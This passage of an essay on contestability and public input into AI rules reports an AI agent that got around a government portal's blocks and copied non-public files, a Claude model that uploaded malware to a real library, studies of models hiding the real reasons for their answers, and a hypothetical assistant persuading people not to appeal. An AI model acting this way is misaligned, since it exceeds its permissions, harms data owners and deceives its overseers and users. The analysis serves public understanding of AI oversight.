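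AI could do the work instead. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth, the government can fund itself by taxing their profits and will lose little by neglecting its citizens' education. If machines do the policing, no officers will be left to refuse an order to clear a square. If AI drafts and interprets the law, people may not be able to follow it without AI's help. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a government that insists on human officials will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so each replacement will look sensible on its own.

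A remedy in one area can also make another area worse. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence over all these systems at once, perhaps for good, while still holding elections.

If they are right, people could keep a legal right to object after losing the leverage that backs it. Courts have no soldiers. When a court orders a ministry to repay 100,000 people, the ministry obeys partly out of habit and respect for the law, and partly because ministers who refused might lose votes, staff or tax revenue. In the reserve-strength model, a challenger's chance of success could fall even if no law changed.

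The main evidence comes from "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Observatory's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation*, a popular article on the history of taxation, claims that representation withers when rulers stop needing taxpayers, even if the formal institutions survive. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that rights can last if people secure them before the money arrives. Oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies, though, so they are weak evidence about a state that needs almost nobody.

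A state's need for its people has also never been enough to make it treat them well. The Australian and Dutch governments relied on their citizens' work and taxes throughout the two welfare scandals. That reliance probably protects a whole population better than a few hundred thousand people on low incomes.

### Who would hold the power?

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence, but doubts that everybody would. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income from them goes to the owners, who are human. A small group of investors, executives and officials would then probably hold enormous power. The post guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intended, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what they intended.

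This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would be disempowered. But it doesn't help someone who wants to challenge a decision, because that small group would rule over her.

The post also suggests that handing decisions to competent, well-behaved AI could be good, since human politicians are often selfish or badly informed. Better decisions would be welcome, but people would still need some way to stop the system if it changed, as they would with Pettit's benevolent despot.

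A gradual loss of control can go unnoticed for years if decisions stay good. This weakens the further objection that a gradual problem gives people time to see it and respond, with AI to help them. They may well respond in time to a problem they can see, but the Dutch state took years to correct even a rule that was already ruining parents.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster and nobody organises against it. He argues that people actually interpret a new technology, quarrel about it and form movements, and that what they expect can matter as much as what happens. For example, a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people still have to decide to walk through.

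Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out opposition. But opponents need things like information and a court that can act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic means of getting it back. The right to contest decisions is one of those means, so it matters whether it would still work if AI made most of the decisions.

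### A million decisions a month

Suppose an agency's AI makes a million decisions a month about benefits and permits, and 30,000 of them (3%) are wrong. A tenth of the people who got a wrong decision appeal, and so do 0.5% of the 970,000 who got a correct one.

The agency receives 3,000 well-founded appeals and 4,850 unfounded ones a month, or 7,850 altogether. If each takes two hours, and a reviewer works 160 hours a month, the agency needs about 98 full-time reviewers. Even if they get every case right, 27,000 unappealed mistakes will stand.

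The assumption that a tenth of wronged people would appeal may be optimistic. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Many of those denials were presumably correct, so the figure doesn't show how often wronged people appeal. But if only 1% of the wronged people in the example appealed, 29,700 mistakes would stand, and the agency could report that complaints had fallen.

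Having a person approve every decision, at two hours per decision, would take 12,500 reviewers. If the 98 had to do it, they would have about 56 seconds for each. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent even less time signing refusals of claims that software had picked out. Over two months they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

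More time helps only if the reviewer can spot what the AI missed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone.

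These experiments count against the idea that a human check will always catch a good system's errors, but they don't show that appeals are pointless. In most of them, the person judged much the same material as the AI, whereas an appeal can bring in new information, such as the hospital contract that Omar's loan form had no box for. A reviewer is more useful when she hears from the person affected than when she reviews the same material again.

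People who challenge an AI's decisions have to stay good at the work themselves. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which institutions come to treat human deliberation as a cost, hand more decisions to AI, and lose the skills they would need to contest the results. The paper argues for this chain but doesn't measure it. Some evidence for the loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, they found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could explain the drop.

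### Eighty-three days

Nobody can challenge an action they don't know about, and in 2026 a government was in that position. An OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. It blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the blocks and copied files that were not public.

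| 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| **12 August** | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| **11 September** | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| **15 September** | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
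| **About 19 September** | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| **24 September** | The government tells the public | 97 |

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the magazine for an earlier report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

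But the case shows how much notice can depend on the party with something to disclose. The government didn't detect the break-in itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it only because another break-in by its agents, at the AI company Hugging Face in July, had led it to review old activity. If the June agent had altered the statistics instead of copying them, officials might have unknowingly relied on false figures for three months. A person refused a benefit because of those figures would have been even worse off, since nobody had to tell her anything.

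The response also supports Jedlička's point that societies push back. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set times and a possible new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. OpenAI told a parliamentary committee that it now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. But Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) points out that the government's statement set no deadlines or penalties and didn't define an out-of-control model.

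The police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. An institution that waits for a complaint can fail to investigate even an incident that the Prime Minister has discussed on television. The new reporting rules should help the government, but individuals would benefit only if somebody also passed the notice on to them.

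### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

If an AI refuses a market trader a licence and explains that her street is too crowded, its explanation will be fluent whether or not crowding contributed to the refusal.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a version of this problem. They asked AI models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rest of the time, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

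Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced what happened inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and other evidence is more encouraging. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint test with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. The reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. So written reasoning may be a fairly good guide to how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there, but a poor one when the answer depends on something simple, such as an applicant's surname, which is the kind of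 factor people usually suspect in cases of discrimination.

Human officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and tribunals have never been able to observe the real reasons directly. Instead, a tribunal asks whether the stated reason fits the facts and whether the official applied it to everyone. It can do the same with AI, and it can also rerun the decision with different facts. If the AI gave crowding as its reason for a refusal, the tribunal could change the file to describe an empty street and run it again. If the AI still refuses, crowding was not the reason. For this test, the council would have to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and the file, and the supplier would have to let the tribunal use them. A council that rents its AI from a company that updates it every month may be unable to do this.

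Abiri suggests that when nobody can explain each decision, institutions could instead publish stable principles on what the system is for and what it won't do, and send short letters in plain language when a decision has serious consequences. The letters would have the same weakness as any other explanation from the model. The published principles are more useful to the trader, at least if they are specific. If they allow four stalls on a street and hers would be the third, her challenge should succeed however the model reached its decision.

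### Deciding whether to object

The trader also has to decide whether to appeal, and she may well ask an AI. Its advice could affect her willingness to act.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues (*Science*, 2025). They found that the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

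These experiments show what AI can do when somebody sets it to persuade. They don't show that benefits agencies use AI to talk people out of appeals, but an agency could end up doing so without planning to. It might reward its assistant for closing enquiries quickly. An assistant that told the trader her case was weak would close more enquiries than one that sent her the form, so over time the agency's assistant could become very good at persuading people not to appeal.

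People can also give up their own judgement willingly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for what it calls situational disempowerment, in which someone's beliefs, values or actions drift from reality or from what the person cares about. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common in those about relationships and personal life. People tended to rate the at-risk conversations higher than others, so user satisfaction would be a bad way to detect the problem. The study adds that deferring to AI isn't harmful in itself, which seems right, since most people defer to their lawyers.

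The trader's adviser should be independent of the council, as a lawyer would be, and should gain nothing from fewer appeals. The trader should also be able to find out who pays for it.

### AI on the challenger's side

An adviser like that could read the trader's refusal, find the rule it relied on, compare it with published decisions and draft the appeal in minutes. Someone who works nights or doesn't write well in the official language could get help that only people with lawyers get now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among their remedies.

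AI could also detect patterns that a person can't. Suppose one faulty rule causes a third of the agency's 30,000 mistakes. About 1,000 of the 7,850 appeals would concern it, but each of the 98 reviewers would meet only about ten of them among 80 cases and might not notice a pattern. A program that read every appeal would encounter all 1,000. The agency could then correct the rule, which would also help the 9,000 people with the same problem who never appealed.

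This works only if the program has access to the cases. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals didn't publish most of its rulings against income averaging, so neither lawyers nor software could have used the unpublished ones.

The increase in appeals is a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that free AI help leads 60% of wronged people to appeal, along with 5% of everyone else, because appealing is free. Instead, a second AI could check all million decisions and pass the doubtful ones to people. In the table, this AI is assumed to flag 80% of the mistakes, or 20% if it shares most of the first AI's blind spots. Either way, it also flags 2% of the correct decisions. A person still spends two hours on each case.

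| | Cases for human reviewers | Reviewers needed | Mistakes left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People appeal unaided** | 7,850 | 98 | 27,000 |
| **AI helps people appeal** | 66,500 | 831 | 12,000 |
| **A different AI checks every decision** | 43,400 | 543 | 6,000 |
| **A similar AI checks every decision** | 25,400 | 318 | 24,000 |

AI help for appellants gets wrongful refusals overturned for 15,000 more people a month, but the agency needs more than eight times as many reviewers to handle the appeals. If it keeps only 98, they will need over eight months to get through each month's appeals, and people wrongly refused will wait behind people whose refusals were correct. Using a different AI to check the agency's decisions works better still, but the agency can switch off a check that it runs on itself. The check would give citizens some control only if an outside body ran it, or if citizens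 could demand its results and bring a challenge when it stopped.

The second AI also has to actually differ from the first. If the agency, the appellant's adviser and the appeal body all use the same company's model, they may agree and all be wrong, as Ruth's lenders were.

AI could take over some of the reviewing too. If it assembled the documents and cut a reviewer's time to half an hour per case, the 43,400 cases would need 136 people instead of 543. It might also decide easy appeals, such as those where the agency plainly used the wrong date of birth. Letting AI dismiss appeals on its own is harder to justify, because the people who lose would have no one to question, and a pattern of wrong dismissals could go unnoticed as easily as the original mistakes. A sensible rule would let AI grant appeals but require a person to make any refusal.

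The agency could also have its reviewers decide 1,000 random cases a month without seeing the AI's decisions. At two hours each, this would take 12 or 13 people. If the true error rate were 3%, the reviewers would usually find between 2% and 4%, close enough to notice if the rate doubled. They would also stay in practice at deciding cases without help. If the agency had to publish the results, the trader's union or an opposition party would know how many mistakes were going uncorrected, even in a month when hardly anyone appealed.

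## Public input on how AI models behave

An agency that uses AI to decide on benefits or permits will often rent a model from one of a few companies, which has already written rules for how the model should behave. Someone who objects to one of those rules has no tribunal to appeal to, but the companies have sometimes asked members of the public for their views. Pettit's theory offers this practice some support. He allows that consultation before a decision can replace protest after it, since people may not need to protest if the government hears their objections while it can still change its plan.

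Suppose Grace, a hospice nurse, finds that families ask an AI model what to expect in a relative's last days. The company that makes the model has told it to be gentle with people in distress, so it often gives them a helpline number instead of an answer. Grace wants the company to change that rule, because correcting one answer wouldn't help the next family.

### When asking first is enough

If the town council wanted to move the bus stop outside the hospice, it might ask the staff before deciding. Grace could tell it that elderly visitors won't manage the hill. The council has a reason to listen, because she could otherwise go to the ombudsman or the local paper, and she can vote against the councillors at the next election. By consulting the staff, the council hears an objection early that it would otherwise have to face later.

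An AI company that ignores Grace has much less to fear. She can switch to another model, but the families will go on using the one they have. The company can choose whether to listen, so she depends on its goodwill even if it listens carefully every time. Asking for public input first can also weaken later protest, because the company can tell objectors that the public was already consulted.

So consultation can stand in for protest only while objectors keep a power they would otherwise have had to use. Five tests help to show whether they have one:

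1. Who sets the questions? If nobody asks about dying, Grace's objection never comes up.
2. Must the company give reasons when it rejects what people told it?
3. Can the public block a rule or amend it?
4. Can a body outside the company enforce these arrangements?
5. Does the process recur whether or not the company feels like repeating it?

A process that fails all five tests may still be worth having, because a company that asks for public input will probably learn something. But only the third test concerns editorial control itself, and if a process fails the fourth, the company could take that control back as soon as someone used it against a rule the company cared about.

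### A thousand Americans pick some rules

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles, the "constitution", guides the model's behaviour. The 2023 list drew on sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a few developers were setting the values of AI models and that the public had little opportunity to give input.

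That year Anthropic tried an alternative with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the design. The two organisations invited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform for large discussions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

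Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to disabled people. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, found that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did as well as the other on language and mathematics. Public input therefore didn't make the model worse on these measures, which had been a reasonable worry.

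The experiment does better on the first test than most later experiments, because Grace could have written a rule about dying and asked others to vote for it. But participants voted on each rule separately, which can cause the same problem as Pettit's budget referendums. A majority might back "Tell people the truth about their illness" while another majority backs "Don't frighten people who are ill". A model talking to Grace's families can't always do both, so somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. Anthropic prepared the final list, removing duplicates and rewording some principles.

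Anthropic used the public's full constitution to train only a research model. It also used one clause, which encouraged respect for disability rights, in training Claude 3, a model it released. Anthropic was free to leave out the other clauses without explaining why, and it did not commit to holding another vote.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI also began seeking public input in 2023, with ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the outset that the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being, and they were mainly a search for methods. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a separate pilot in June 2023, in which the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed Americans to rank the AI risks that worried them most. The ranking was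 meant to inform OpenAI's tests and release criteria.

OpenAI later sought public input on its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour for pilot studies, which informed some changes in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August, OpenAI followed with a larger effort to turn such views into amendments. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that it recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States.

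OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and asked participants, who did not read the Spec, to rank four possible answers to each. Each person did this for five to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, and could write their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

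Four answers make six pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, 80% means the ranker agreed with a person on nearly five of them, compared with an average of three for a random ordering. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had also learned from data on human preferences, so that training, and not the Spec, may explain part of the agreement. The disagreements clustered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where people are especially likely to want a say.

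OpenAI's researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, and an internal review decided which to accept. OpenAI adopted some, including one on political content, and put off others. It declined two, which would have allowed erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI explained that people who judge single conversations can't see some dangers, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

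This was a serious reason, and OpenAI published it along with the participants' answers, so outsiders can check the work. On the second test, OpenAI did more than anyone required. But it didn't go back to ask participants whether the amendments reflected what they had meant. It also warned that it was less likely to change a rule the higher its priority in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

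This process might not have helped Grace. A researcher reviewing the answers inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs that someone was suicidal. That preference is sensible, but a company acting on it might make its model quicker to offer a helpline, and Grace would have had no chance to tell anyone about the families. The people a company consults may not be the people a rule harms, which is a strong reason to let people object after the rule takes effect as well as before.

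In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and "human agency", meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It made many other changes, including to the rules on which instructions take priority, and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within the limits set by both. OpenAI invited comments on the new version.

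Under this arrangement, a user has a say over her own conversations. Grace can tell the model to give her plain facts, but she can't make it do the same for families who don't know they could ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms that help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but OpenAI decides when to use collective alignment and what it covers.

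### Judges, clergy and 81,000 users

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a constitution of about 80 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree*, the company treats it as "the final authority" on how Claude should behave, and all other training should be consistent with it. Anthropic also says that publishing it lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended and give useful feedback.

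More than a dozen outsiders reviewed Anthropic's constitution, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Zittrain said Anthropic had openly acknowledged that its constitution does not come from the governed, as a country's is supposed to.

Later that year Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reported dialogues with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to xskill's Russian summary, also titled *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic intends the dialogues to influence the constitution. It also reports that after one dialogue discussed mentors as an outside conscience, researchers tested a tool that reminded Claude of its ethical commitments at key moments, and Claude misbehaved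 noticeably less. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI.

These exercises reached far more people than the 2023 experiment, including some who had thought about ethics all their lives. But Anthropic chose the reviewers and the groups, and neither they nor the 81,000 voted on the rules. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the constitution doesn't name anyone who must approve changes to it. He thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, and would settle for a promise from Anthropic to always consult the philosopher Amanda Askell and the latest version of Claude, and to say publicly if it overrides either. This would take little effort and would meet part of the second test, but neither Askell nor Claude represents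 the public.

Even a rule that Grace had won might not reach the families. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's in-house think tank, told the Harvard audience that he couldn't promise Claude would follow the constitution every time. Mythos 5, the most advanced Claude model, had wrongly convinced itself that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. An outside body that enforced the public's rules would therefore have to test the model, because the text alone wouldn't show whether the company had kept its word. (Kingsland floated a competition to find cases in which Claude acts unconstitutionally, which would at least help people notice them.)

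### Meta's Oversight Board

Since 2020, people who disagree with Meta about whether a post should stay on Facebook or Instagram have been able to appeal to its Oversight Board, an outside panel of lawyers, journalists, academics and others. The Board chooses which appeals to hear, publishes its reasons, and can order Meta to restore a post or take it down. Meta has promised to obey unless doing so would break the law.

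In an early case, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer because the photographs showed symptoms on women's bodies. After the Board took the case, the company restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, and recommended that the company tell users when software has removed their posts and let them appeal to a person. In Robodebt, by contrast, cancelling Madeleine Masterton's debt was enough to end her case.

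But the Board's power has about the same limit as the Australian tribunal's did. Its rulings bind Meta on particular posts, and Meta has said it will treat identical posts in similar circumstances the same way where it can. The Board's views on the policy behind a ruling are only advice, which Meta must answer in public, normally within 60 days, but may reject. The Board also hears very few cases. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta's.

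The Board's independence has limits too. Meta designed the Board, defined its powers and funds it through a trust. The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the Board for one unwelcome ruling, but Meta largely decides whether to keep funding it.

None of this covers how Meta's AI models behave. Meta has consulted the public on that through Community Forums, in which a sample of people read briefing materials, discuss a question in small groups and answer a survey. The first on AI chatbots, in 2023, involved about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants can only advise Meta on how a chatbot should talk to everyone, although a single user can get a binding ruling on one photograph. Google DeepMind has also gathered views on model behaviour in a research project called STELA, through discussions with women and members of three ethnic minorities in the United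 States.

### Grading a transfer of power

People have tried to measure participation for a long time. In 1969 the American planning official Sherry Arnstein drew a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, among the forms of tokenism. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, adapt the idea to AI, borrowing also from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. They ask how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. Applied to the rule that Grace dislikes, their levels would look like this:

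| Level | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| **0** | The company writes it alone |
| **1** | The company asks a public panel for recommendations and interprets them as it likes |
| **2** | The panel writes it, and it takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| **3** | The panel writes it, and the company can't veto it if it is feasible |
| **4** | As at level 3, and a panel must meet whenever a set event occurs, such as the release of a new model |
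| **5** | Public bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's 2023 experiment was "arguably" at level 1 and could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's rules beforehand. The group, two of whom worked for Meta, also puts Meta's forums at level 1. It rates the Oversight Board at level 4 for single posts but level 1 for policy. The group notes that the Board was never meant to represent the public, so its level 4 rating measures only how much power Meta gave up, not who received it.

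The levels are an awkward fit for Pettit's idea of editing. At level 2 the public is the author and the company is the editor, which reverses his arrangement. If a company wrote the rules and a public panel could only accept or reject them, the panel's decision would be binding and might count as level 3. Yet the voters in Oregon's school districts had the same power and often got little from it. The paper partly deals with this in a separate list of qualities, which includes whether the public is represented when people propose decisions as well as when they make them. It also warns against moving up the levels too quickly, since a binding decision by a badly informed panel may be worse than good advice.

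### Why companies keep the last word

OpenAI gives the fullest defence of its position. Its participants compared answers to one prompt at a time, without weighing principles against each other, and could not see whether a permissive rule might allow large-scale manipulation. The company also has to consider what its models can do, such as whether they can reliably tell what a user intends. It expects that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, so it would rather let people adjust the model themselves.

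Ovadya and colleagues answer the last point well. They would leave most choices to individuals, but not those that affect other people, and they add that switching AI systems is harder than it sounds when the system is built into a device or service. The other reasons are good grounds for a company to refuse a particular amendment, but they don't justify letting it refuse without a procedure, a deadline or a published answer. A company that worried about hidden dangers could accept level 2, keep its veto, and say what the danger was each time it used it. If that would reveal too much about how to abuse the model, the company could explain the refusal to an independent reviewer.

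Critics suspect that companies consult people because it looks good. Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge claim that they considered every side while nothing changes. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing" in machine learning. OpenAI's survey is open to this criticism. OpenAI introduced it by saying that no single institution should define how an ideal AI behaves, but then described a process in which OpenAI itself picked the prompts and approved the amendments.

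The charge that companies consult the public only for cover is easy to overstate. OpenAI listed its own doubts about the survey's legitimacy, and a company seeking only cover would be unlikely to publish its data for critics to analyse. Critics also don't need to know a company's motives. If it claims that the public helped to write its rules, people can ask which rules changed, whether the company had wanted to keep the old ones, and what it would have had to do if it had disagreed. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the public's input changed one clause in the rules of a released model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* defends the experiment as a pilot of one method among several, which seems fair for a pilot but would be a poor defence of a permanent arrangement.

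*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a stronger form of public input. One hundred randomly chosen Americans would serve two-year terms on a council and, after three months of briefings, select three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for consideration, and a government centre would test how models trained on each one behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three, but any company could decline and sell to other customers.

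As with a vote between complete budgets, much of the power would stay with whoever wrote the candidate constitutions, but later councils could amend them. Grace would still struggle, because she wants to change one rule and would have to collect signatures for an entire constitution. She would do better to persuade a member of the council. The arrangement would last only as long as the government wanted it, so a company with influence in Washington might find it easier to get the council abolished than to obey it.

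The table applies the five tests to these processes and to Frazier's proposal.

| | Who sets the questions? | Reasons for rejecting input? | Can the public block or amend? | Can an outside body enforce it? | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's public constitution, 2023** | Anthropic, but participants could add rules | Not required | No | No | No commitment to repeat it |
| **OpenAI's grants, 2023** | OpenAI and the teams it funded | Not required | No | No | One round |
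| **OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025** | OpenAI | Not required, but it published some | No | No | When OpenAI chooses |
| **Anthropic's reviewers and dialogues, 2026** | Anthropic | Not required | No | No | When Anthropic chooses |
| **OpenAI's invitation to comment, 2026** | OpenAI writes the text, and anyone may comment | Not required | No | No | When OpenAI revises the text |
| **Google DeepMind's STELA** | The researchers | Not required | No | No | A research project |
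| **Meta's Community Forums** | Meta | Not required | No | No | When Meta chooses |
| **Oversight Board, single posts** | Users and Meta bring cases, and the Board picks | Meta can't reject a ruling unless it would break the law | Users can't, but the Board can on appeal | The Board rules, under powers that Meta granted | Yes |
| **Oversight Board, policy advice** | Meta or the Board | Yes, Meta must answer publicly | No | No | Yes, alongside its cases |
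| **Frazier's proposed council** | Companies, researchers and petitioners submit the options | Not specified | Yes, through the council | Yes, through federal contracts | Yes, with a new council every two years |
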